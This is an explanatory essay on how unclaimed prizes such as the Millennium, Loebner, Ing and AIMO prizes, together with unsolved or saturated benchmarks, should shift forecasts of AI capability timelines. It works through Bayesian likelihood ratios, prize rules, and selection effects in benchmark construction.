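# Unclaimed prizes and unsolved benchmarks as evidence about when AI will gain a capability

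## What a standing challenge can and cannot tell a forecaster

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from public tests of what machines can do, such as a cash prize for solving a hard problem or a set of questions that every current system fails. While a test remains unsolved, people cite the lack of a solution as evidence that the capability is far off. When a system passes, often with little warning, they cite its success as evidence that much more is near.

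Many people made the second argument in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected people to remember the proof as the moment they saw that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

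Both arguments have some merit, but the strength of each depends almost entirely on how probable the outcome was in the first place. People tend to make both arguments without considering that probability.

### Terms

A *standing challenge* is a publicly stated task, with or without a prize, that nobody has yet been recognized for meeting. A *prize* is the reward a sponsor promises to whoever meets the challenge. The best-known prizes in mathematics date from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million, as Golden reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

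The *threshold* is the score or result at which the challenge counts as met, and it may differ from the point at which an AI gains the ability. In early December 2026, two weeks after proof-checking software had verified Alpöge's proof, the institute was still withholding the money because its rules also require that mathematicians understand a proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). A forecaster who inferred that week that there was no proof because the prize was unclaimed would have been wrong.

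A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks rarely have an official score that counts as solving them, so people choose one. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as surpassed once some model gets at least 80% of it right. By that measure, nearly every pre-2025 benchmark in its collection had already been surpassed by at least one family of models.

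*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top models (five in its analysis) are statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. It calls a benchmark stagnated when only the first condition holds. The difference matters to a forecaster because the leading systems on a stagnated benchmark are still short of the ceiling, so the challenge stands, whereas a saturated benchmark has almost nothing left to measure. The two are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 widely used benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study showed high or very high saturation. Age made less difference than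 one might expect, with a rate of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two.

A *capability timeline* is a forecast of when AI will be able to do a stated thing. Ideally it is a probability distribution (for example, a 10% chance by the end of next year and a 50% chance within six years), because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The practical question is how far an unmet challenge should shift that distribution.

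### The rule behind both arguments

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which could be used to dismiss an unclaimed prize, is false in many ordinary cases. For example, if a bear visiting a snowbound cabin would probably leave tracks, then looking for tracks and finding none is evidence that no bear came. The inference fails if nobody looked. It also fails if a friend staying in the cabin would cover up any bear tracks, because the snow would then be clean either way. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) takes a compatible view, that the textbook examples of this supposed fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

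An unclaimed prize or unsolved benchmark is evidence that AI lacks an ability only to the extent that an attempt would probably have succeeded if AI had that ability.

Stephens is careful to add that this gives the direction of the change and leaves its size open. For the size a forecaster needs actual numbers and Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability after an observation. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

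odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that some existing AI system has a certain ability, then learns that a prize for demonstrating it is still unclaimed. Assume for now that nobody could win without a system that has the ability. If no such system exists, the prize is certain to be unclaimed. If one does, whether someone has claimed the prize depends on how hard people tried.

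Say the ability would have produced a win 90% of the time. Then the prize would have stayed unclaimed only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the odds drop from 3 to 7 to 0.3 to 7. That is a probability of about 4%. Now say the ability would have produced a win only 10% of the time, because few people tried. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, the odds become 2.7 to 7, and the probability is still about 28%. So the same headline, "prize still unclaimed", nearly settles the matter in the first case and barely touches it in the second. (With an even chance of a win, the answer would be about 18%.)

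Most of the disagreement should therefore be about that chance of a win, which is easy to overestimate because several steps must all succeed. Somebody with access to a capable system has to enter, use the system well, and then convince the judges. If those steps have chances of 60%, 50% and 33%, none of which looks hopeless, the chance of a recognised win is about 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to the second argument. The example assumes that nobody could win without the ability, so a win would prove it. Suppose that a system lacking the ability would still win 10% of the time, through leaked answers or some shortcut, while one that has it would win 90% of the time. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the 30% probability to about 79%. If shortcuts worked as often as the real ability, the ratio would be 1 and a win would be no evidence of the ability. People who argue that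 much more is near have a broader hypothesis in mind, something like "AI now has a general skill that will soon conquer other problems too". A win strongly supports that hypothesis only if a system that is good at this one task and little else would be unlikely to win.

Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the starting estimate. In the original example, where a win is proof, the forecaster gives the hard-fought prize a 27% chance of being won, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 73% chance of going unclaimed, which would lower it to 4%. The weighted average is the starting 30%. For the neglected prize, the chances are 3% and 97%. Someone who would raise their estimate sharply after a win but barely change it after a failure is consistent only if they expected failure all along. A sceptic who lowers the estimate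 for each unclaimed prize must also raise it when somebody wins one.

### Three claims that people run together

The 30% in the example was the probability that the ability exists today. People who cite an unmet challenge usually want to conclude more than that. They shift between three claims: that no one can do the task now, that no one will do it soon, and that AI in general is far from human ability. An unmet challenge bears most directly on the first claim, but even that claim needs other evidence to support it.

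A forecaster who concludes that nobody can meet a challenge because nobody has met it is assuming that capable people made a proper attempt and that the world would have heard of a success. Either assumption can be wrong. A model's score depends on its prompts, its tools and how much computation it gets, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability which leaves these out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail when given one bare attempt without tools often succeed with a better set-up. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so testers have no clear point at which they have tried enough. Successes may also go unreported. *Benchmark-Based Comparative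 Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found whole domains with no published scores for Indian models, and concluded that nobody can tell whether the models lack ability in those domains or the results just haven't been reported.

If many serious, well-equipped attempts fail, a forecaster's estimate can drop to something like the 4% in the example. That is low enough for most purposes, even though no number of failures can rule out that some other attempt would succeed.

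The fact that a problem is unsolved today doesn't show how fast AI is progressing, so it can't by itself support a forecast that no one will solve the problem soon. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a staff member asked Claude to make a real attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude failed but improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been a fair description of that week, but the proof came a little over three months later.

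Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, collects older cases. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that such predictions express a state of mind, "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. The feeling is about equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

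These cases are hand-picked. Yudkowsky grants that plenty of people have said "fifty years" and been right, but nobody tells stories about them. So the anecdotes are no reason to think that any particular capability is near. They do make it hard to judge how far off a capability is from how difficult it seems to an expert now, particularly since the tools change. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate could do in a week what had once been the best that neural network researchers could do at all. The most common answer was five. This was an informal poll of strangers, but the history of benchmarks also suggests fast progress. On the podcast of the research group Epoch AI, the host said that most benchmarks stay useful for months, and the really good ones for a year or two. One of the durable ones was GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and cross-checked.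 It appeared at the end of 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, said it was saturated about two years later.

A record of how often comparable challenges are solved would help supply the missing premise, and so would a trend in the scores below the threshold. A forecaster who has only a run of failures can at least get a number from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that the next try succeeds given the record of past tries.

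The third claim, that AI in general is far from human ability, is the hardest to support with a single challenge. It assumes that the challenge represents the rest of what people do. It also requires a comparison with people, which is easy to forget when the challenge is famous. When Alpöge announced the proof, no mathematician working without AI had won recognition for proving the Riemann hypothesis either, after more than 150 years, so AI's earlier failures could hardly show that it was below the human level. (Williams reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.) A task that most adults manage and every AI system fails is better evidence, but strictly it establishes only that one gap exists, not that there are many gaps or that this one is wide.

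One unmet challenge also can't settle when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because the target is vague. AGI usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, but small changes in wording move expert forecasts of such things by decades. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine learning conferences. Asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, respondents gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years. A randomly chosen subset was asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

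The assumption that a challenge represents other tasks is just as necessary when the challenge is solved. Williams raises the possibility that the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. GPQA raised a similar but smaller worry, because people went from "it answers PhD-level questions" to "it can do PhD-level science". Burnham gave a modest reply on the podcast, saying he was fairly sure that models with high GPQA scores could also answer other questions of that kind.

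A careful reader of either argument therefore first checks what the rules count as success and who tried, then asks how the challenge was chosen. The reader next estimates the waiting time from the record of failure, and can correct that estimate using progress below the threshold and forecasts made while the challenge stood. If a system meets the challenge, the reader updates on the win, judges separately how much it shows about other abilities, and decides last what the challenge supports.

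## Check what the rules count as success and who tried

A prize is unclaimed when its sponsor has not paid it out. A task is undone when nobody has managed it. Forecasters slide from the first to the second because a sponsor's list of winners is easy to look up and the true state of the art is not. Six checks help to estimate the chance that the ability, if it existed, would have led to a recognised win:

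1. What must an entrant show? The sponsor may want more than the ability itself, such as a journal article or the model's code.
2. Who verifies a success, and how long do they take? Until they finish, the prize is unclaimed whether the work is right or wrong.
3. What resources do the rules allow? A cap on computing time can exclude methods that work.
4. Who is eligible?
5. Who actually entered, and was the money worth their trouble?
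6. Is the offer still open? Nobody can claim a prize that has lapsed.

### The Millennium Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute has made one award in the 26 years since it announced its seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, sets four conditions. An outlet that meets the institute's standards must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since publication, mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must answer the questions in the problem's official description. The outlet normally has to be a refereed publication of worldwide repute, but the institute can relax this requirement if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

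The institute takes no submissions, so a solver can't speed things up by applying. It watches the field instead, because it expects that a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". Once it judges that a solution has won general acceptance, it decides whether to examine the work. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It may still award nothing, and it doesn't have to tell the solver why.

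Some successes might not count. For the Navier–Stokes problem, and for P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), the institute puts an answer in either direction through its standard evaluation. But if someone finds a counterexample to one of the other conjectures, the institute may decide that the problem survives in an amended form and pay only a small sum from other funds. An AI system could therefore refute a famous conjecture as stated without winning the $1 million.

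The one award shows how long the process can take. Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether a closed three-dimensional shape must be topologically a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigoriy Perelman posted a proof in online preprints in 2002 and 2003. Dozens of mathematicians then spent several years filling in the details and checking them, and their accounts ran to several book-length manuscripts, according to Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted*. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) announced the prize on 18 March 2010, after two panels of mathematicians and its own directors had considered it. Counting unawarded prizes in 2008 would therefore have given seven open problems instead of the actual six.

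Perelman then turned down the money for the Poincaré conjecture, even though the institute had recognised his proof. The Associated Press (2010), citing the Interfax agency, reported that he thought his contribution was no greater than that of Richard Hamilton, who had first suggested a programme for the solution.

Two more problems are now in the same position. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September 2026, and Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November. Even if a qualifying journal had printed the Riemann proof the day it was announced, the two-year wait would run until 20 November 2028. The prize cannot be awarded before then, whatever AI can do, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a forecaster can learn nothing about AI from the lack of an award.

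Two years may well be optimistic. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the verified proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The 2018 rules require general acceptance and don't mention understanding, but the institute now says that acceptance comes from understanding. It granted that the rules date from a time when formal proof verification was far less developed, but defended the unhurried pace.

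This policy is reasonable for a body whose stated mission is to further mathematical thought, but it makes the prize a poor guide for forecasters, because the only step left is for people to absorb the proof. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts the proof's length at 17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages.

Eligibility could hold up an award too. Under the rules, the institute can award a prize to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, and must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. Forshaw reported that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said of the Riemann prize that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided". It is quite possible that mathematicians will fully accept an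 AI-assisted proof but nobody will ever get the money for it.

The prize money mattered little to OpenAI. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity behind the Navier–Stokes result, ten times the prize. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize and wanted recognition for its models. Since the institute takes no applications, this decision matters mainly if it means the proof never reaches a qualifying journal. A forecaster who compared only the prize with the cost would have wrongly concluded that no company would try, because the prestige of solving a problem this famous is worth more than the prize money.

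AI forecasters should therefore ignore the award and look for an announced proof that experts or proof-checking software have accepted. By that measure, the Millennium problems were fairly good challenges. The rules set no limit on computation, the problems were famous, and news of a solution would have spread within hours. Before September 2026, the absence of any accepted proof was strong evidence that nobody had published one. It was weaker evidence about what AI could have done with a serious effort, because few groups had spent close to $10 million trying.

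### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner launched his prize for conversation programs in 1990. It followed Alan Turing's proposal that judges chat by text with hidden partners and try to tell the machine from the person. Each year a bronze award, originally $2,000, went to the most humanlike program. Nobody won the two larger prizes for programs that judges could not tell from people, which were $25,000 for text alone and $100,000 for a test that also involved sound and images.

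*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Stuart Shieber's account of the first contest, lists a prize committee that included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Willard Van Orman Quine and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The entrants were less prominent. In 2008 the organisers received thirteen entries, and five programs took part in the final, where judges had five minutes for each pair of conversations. Individuals and small teams had built most of them. The winner, Elbot, came from a company called Artificial Solutions. In 2004 and 2005 the contest took place in Loebner's apartment. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the prize a publicity stunt.

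Even the top award would have paid for perhaps one engineer for a year, and winning the contest, unlike proving the Riemann hypothesis, would have brought little prestige among researchers. The strongest groups therefore had almost no reason to enter, so the unclaimed $100,000 is weak evidence about what they could have built. Sceptics were right that nobody in 2008 had a program that could keep up a long conversation like a person, but they had better evidence for this than the unclaimed prize.

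The final Loebner Prize contest, in 2019, replaced the judges' panel with a public vote and dropped the human competitors, so no program could have passed the original test that year. The prize was defunct by 2020, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The larger Loebner prizes will therefore never be claimed, and that isn't evidence about the language models that came later.

### The Ing Prize

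The Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki funded a yearly tournament for programs that play the board game Go. According to computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*, from 1998, the winning program went on to play three inseis, young players of near-professional strength, starting with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Each time it won a match, it could try again with one fewer stone. A program that won with no handicap would earn NT$40 million, worth more than US$1 million.

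That is far more than the Loebner Prize offered, but it still didn't draw large teams. Until 1998, individuals had written essentially all the programs. The last tournament, in November 2000, had 14 entrants, and full-time programmers worked on the leading programs. The winner, a Chinese program called Wulu, then lost all three games to local youngsters despite a nine-stone head start, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*.

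A bigger team might have gained a few stones but probably couldn't have closed such a large gap by 2000. So while the offer stood, the unclaimed million was decent evidence that computers were far below professional level, mostly because everyone could see how badly the best entrants lost.

Even that margin depended on who was playing. According to a computer-go.info page on games between people and programs, somebody who studies a program's weaknesses can improve by nine stones or more against it. In 1995, two of three inseis lost to the program HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a far weaker amateur, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won, after spending many games learning to exploit its mistakes. He played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. "Beat a professional" is therefore ambiguous unless the rules specify how much practice the professional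 gets against the program.

The Ing prize could no longer be won after 2000, but the Taipei Times (2006) still mentioned the uncollected million when it described Go as the game in which humans reigned supreme. The article also reported that no program had come close, which was better evidence than the uncollected prize, because by then a program could have beaten every professional without winning any money from it. Google's AlphaGo won a different US$1 million when it beat the top Korean player Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, as Focus Taiwan reported, and the Ing money remains uncollected ten years later.

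### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize has attracted thousands of teams, but its terms exclude most of the strongest systems. It began in November 2023 with a $10 million fund to encourage a publicly shared model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school students. Half of the fund is a grand prize for the first model to reach that standard in an approved competition. Progress contests on Kaggle offer smaller sums for scores on 50 problems. Under the published terms of one contest, most of the money was for the first team to get at least 47 right. Winners had to publish their code, data and model parameters, so a company that sells access to a closed model could enter only by giving the model away.

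The contest's results lagged behind the state of the art from early on. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the winning team in the second contest solved 34 problems in five hours on four L4 chips. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, cites a March 2025 evaluation in which commercial models with enough computation solved all 50 of that contest's problems. A few months later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level at the IMO with 35 points out of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got a perfect score there in July 2026.

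The third contest drew more than 4,000 teams, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026). Entry was cheap. Nitarach, for example, used a free off-the-shelf model and did no training. Nakago, another entrant, said in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (2026) that a score of 47 was worth about $1.5 million and that nobody reached it.

Each entry had one H100, a data-centre chip, for five hours, which works out at six minutes a problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives an idea of how tight that is. NVIDIA's Nemotron system scored 30 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold cutoff, and used about 4,800 GPU-hours on six problems. That is 800 hours a problem against a tenth of an hour, or some 8,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, since the IMO demands full proofs and the AIMO contest only a number, but no adjustment for that would make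 the two tests alike. (The ARC Prize, whose grand prize also went unclaimed in 2025, limits computation too.)

Nitarach's experiments show where the entrants fell short. The same system scored between 34 and 42 over 21 runs, averaging 39.3. It made up to eight attempts at each problem and submitted the answer that won a weighted vote. The organisers found that when the same model made 20 attempts at each problem, at least one was right on about 45 or 46 of the 50 problems, and with 100 attempts, on about 49. So the model could usually find the right answer, but it often couldn't tell it from the wrong ones in the time available. Nakago adds that luck played a large part, because programs had to take the problems one at a time in random order without knowing how hard the later ones would be.

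The conclusion a forecaster should draw from the lack of a winner depends on the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that an open model can get 47 of these problems right in five hours on one H100. If that were true, there was perhaps an 80% chance that one of the 4,000 teams trying for the $1.5 million would have won (the figure is a guess). The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, which counts heavily against the hypothesis. A broader hypothesis is that some AI system can solve 47 such problems. Most of the systems likely to have that ability could not enter, so the ratio is close to 1, and results outside the contest had already shown that this hypothesis was true.

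The organisers still emphasise openness. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) launched a contest in which experts grade proofs and entrants may use only three families of fully open models.

### The same checks for benchmarks

A low benchmark score can mislead in similar ways to an unclaimed prize, although a benchmark has no sponsor who can withhold money. The answer key may contain mistakes, the testers may have used a weak set-up, or the best systems may not have been tested.

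Suppose 6 of a benchmark's 100 questions have the wrong official answer. A system that answers everything correctly scores 94. One that can solve 97% of the questions scores about 91, and a reader who assumes the maximum is 100 will think it has nine points left to gain when it has three. If the threshold for success were 95, no system could reach it through ability alone, and people could cite the unsolved benchmark as evidence against AI indefinitely. A score above 94 would be a bad sign, because a system can match a wrong official answer only by luck, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or by having seen the answers. Questions with several defensible answers lower the maximum in much the same way.

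Errors in the answer key are best sought among the questions that strong systems miss. If several independently built systems agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should recheck the key. Repeated attempts can also help to estimate the highest achievable score. Answers in the third AIMO contest were whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, so 100 random guesses would include a given official answer only about one time in a thousand. Since 100 attempts by an open model included the official answer to about 49 of the 50 problems, probably no more than one or two official answers were wrong, unless the model made the same mistakes as the problem-setters. The threshold of 47 was therefore achievable, and the failure to meet it was a real failure under the contest's limits.

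Grading errors can also make a system look better than it is. During the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's developers had a model estimate the score as the run went on. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, both that estimate and another model-based evaluation gave credit for proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders gave only one point each. The check on who verifies a success therefore also applies when a developer announces that a benchmark has been solved.

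Test conditions can matter even more than the answer key. Lean-Eval is a set of 304 problems for AI systems that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an official score of 112, or 37%. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which the system solves, reviews, keeps notes and verifies over many sessions. This workflow scored 251, or 83%. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* sets the standard for a solved benchmark at 80%, which the workflow met and the official score did not. The higher score is the better guide to what a determined user could achieve.

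Finally, researchers can usually test only the systems they have access to. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The best system got six right, and on 12 June Nature reported the result under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Less than three months later, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which came from an internal model. The same model produced the broad set of results that OpenAI published that October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

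The June score of 6 out of 10 applied only to the systems tested, under the conditions of that test, but a reader of the headline could easily have taken it for the limit of AI in general. The test did not necessarily miss a far stronger system. OpenAI may not have had that model in June, and part of the difference surely came from the 10,000 agents it ran for 88 hours.

### How much each unclaimed prize showed

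| Prize | Status in December 2026 | What the lack of an award showed | What it did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Prize, Poincaré conjecture | Awarded in 2010, over seven years after the first preprint; Perelman declined the money | From 2002 to 2010, only that checking and deliberation were slow | Whether the problem was still open |
| Millennium Prizes, Navier–Stokes and Riemann | No award; the rules require two years from qualifying publication, and the institute is undecided about AI-assisted work | Since the autumn of 2026, nothing about AI | Whether AI could solve the problems, which it has |
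| Loebner Prize, two larger awards | Defunct since about 2020 | That chat programs by small teams could not pass as people | What a well-funded laboratory could have built, or anything about later language models |
| Ing Prize, top award | Lapsed after the 2000 tournament | Up to 2000, that Go programs were far below professional strength | Anything about Go programs after 2000 |
| AIMO Prize, score of 47 out of 50 | Nobody reached it in the third contest, in 2026 | That no entrant's open model could find and select 47 right answers in five hours on one chip | Whether AI could solve olympiad problems, which closed models had done by 2025 |

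## Correct for how the challenge was chosen

A challenge can pass all of these checks and still mislead a forecaster, because somebody picked it from many others. People who want an example of something AI can't do will drop any candidate that turns out to be too easy. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the way people pick cases is related to what they want to measure.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes this search from the benchmark maker's side. For years, makers could write questions that AI would fail even though they were text-only, easy to grade and took an expert only a few hours. By May 2026 this had stopped working. The newsletter advised makers to give up at least one of these features and find "places where models still struggle". At a staff retreat, for example, Epoch's team bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled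 the parts, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best systems scored about 40%. People can probably finish the task in well under half an hour.

That is a real gap, but finding one is weak evidence about how far AI has to go. Suppose determined challenge makers had a 99% chance of finding a task that AI fails if AI were two years from matching experts at nearly everything, and a 100% chance if it were twenty years away. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so a forecaster who hears that they found such a task should barely change their forecast.

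### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how they filtered the questions:

1. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote questions. The organisers offered co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.
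2. The organisers tried each question on several leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. A multiple-choice question went through if the models did worse, on average, than random guessing.
3. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that had stumped the models.
4. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors to improve these questions, which left about 6,000 candidates.
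5. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private, to detect models that had merely adapted to the public ones.

Fewer than one attempt in five got past the models. Some attempts may have been new versions of an earlier question, so this isn't the share of expert questions that the models failed. On the questions that survived, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, the best of the launch models that could read images, scored 8.0%. The organisers say that the low scores are "partially by design", so they don't show that GPT-4o knew almost nothing that experts know.

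A forecaster would learn more from the models' score on all the questions experts submitted, including those the filter removed. Even that score would somewhat understate what the models knew, because the contributors were trying to beat them and could win money if they did.

The filter also makes later scores rise faster than ability. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 gives an example. A benchmark maker tests a model and keeps only the 30% of questions the model gets wrong, so it scores 0% on the benchmark at launch. A second model that is equally good, but whose mistakes are independent of the first model's, will score 70%.

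Real models tend to fail on the same questions, as shash42 acknowledges, so the jump should be smaller. Suppose 20% of the original questions are beyond both models, and each model gets 87.5% of the others right and misses the rest at random. Each again scores 70%. Two-thirds of the questions the maker keeps are too hard for both models and one-third are random misses, so the second model scores about 29% on the new benchmark. If the maker keeps only questions that three such models all fail, hardly any random misses remain, and a fourth equally good model would score under 1%.

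Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions against several models, and the organisers attribute the launch models' small scores to this kind of randomness. That suggests the randomness added less than ten percentage points. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard in February 2026. Those gains look too large to be mostly an effect of the filter.

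When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, so they did not treat the low scores as a sign that AI would take long to improve. If anything, their forecast was too optimistic. They also wrote that the exam might be the last academic exam models need but was "far from the last benchmark for AI".

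### Aiming above the frontier

Many benchmark makers regard a low score at launch as a sign of quality. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, wanted benchmarks on which the best AI systems "perform miserably" by design, so that researchers would work on what was missing. He held up SWE-bench as an example to follow. It tests whether systems can fix real software problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the leading system at the time scored 12.5%.

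Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, went further. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, report that he advised a "-200%" mindset, which means writing questions so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero. In practice, El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark launches, and they consider a benchmark that starts at 80% already dead.

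Benchmark makers have a reason not to make their questions too hard. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model how well a question separates the leading systems. They assume that a question separates them best when its difficulty is close to what they can manage, because they all pass much easier questions and fail much harder ones. They also assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, since few people can write the hardest ones. A maker who accepts both assumptions will write questions somewhat harder than the leading systems can manage, and will write harder ones once those systems improve.

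### Why unsolved benchmarks don't run out

A toy model shows what this habit does to the number of unsolved benchmarks. Put ability and difficulty on one scale, measured in points. The best AI system improves by *g* points a year. Makers publish *c* new benchmarks a year, each *d* points above the best system of the day, and a benchmark is solved once the best system reaches its level. Then

lifetime of a benchmark = d / g years

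number unsolved at any time = c × d / g

The second line follows because the unsolved benchmarks are exactly those that makers published in the last *d*/*g* years, at a rate of *c* a year. For example, if makers publish 20 benchmarks a year, each set 10 points above a frontier that rises by 5 points a year, then each benchmark stays unsolved for two years and 40 are unsolved at any given time.

| What happens | c | d | g | Lifetime | Unsolved |
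|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 years | 40 |
| Progress doubles, makers carry on as before | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 20 |
| Progress doubles, makers aim twice as high | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 years | 40 |
| Progress doubles, makers publish twice as many | 40 | 10 | 10 | 1 year | 40 |
| Progress halves, makers aim half as high | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 years | 40 |

Someone who counts unsolved benchmarks every January would find 40 each time in four of these five worlds, although progress is four times as fast in some of them as in another. The formula doesn't include human ability. If human experts were at 100 points, there would be 40 unsolved benchmarks when the best system was at 30, and there could still be 40 when it was at 130. Makers can already write tests above the human level, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of mathematical problems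 that people have tried and failed to solve.

The model leaves out the time it takes to build a benchmark. If makers fix the difficulty six months before they publish, AI keeps improving in those six months, and a benchmark that would have lasted two years lasts only one and a half after release. When progress is fast enough, AI can solve a benchmark before anyone outside has seen it. This happened to parts of MirrorCode, in which a system must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who develops it, said in the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that many of the early tasks were already saturated. AI had completed one that he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

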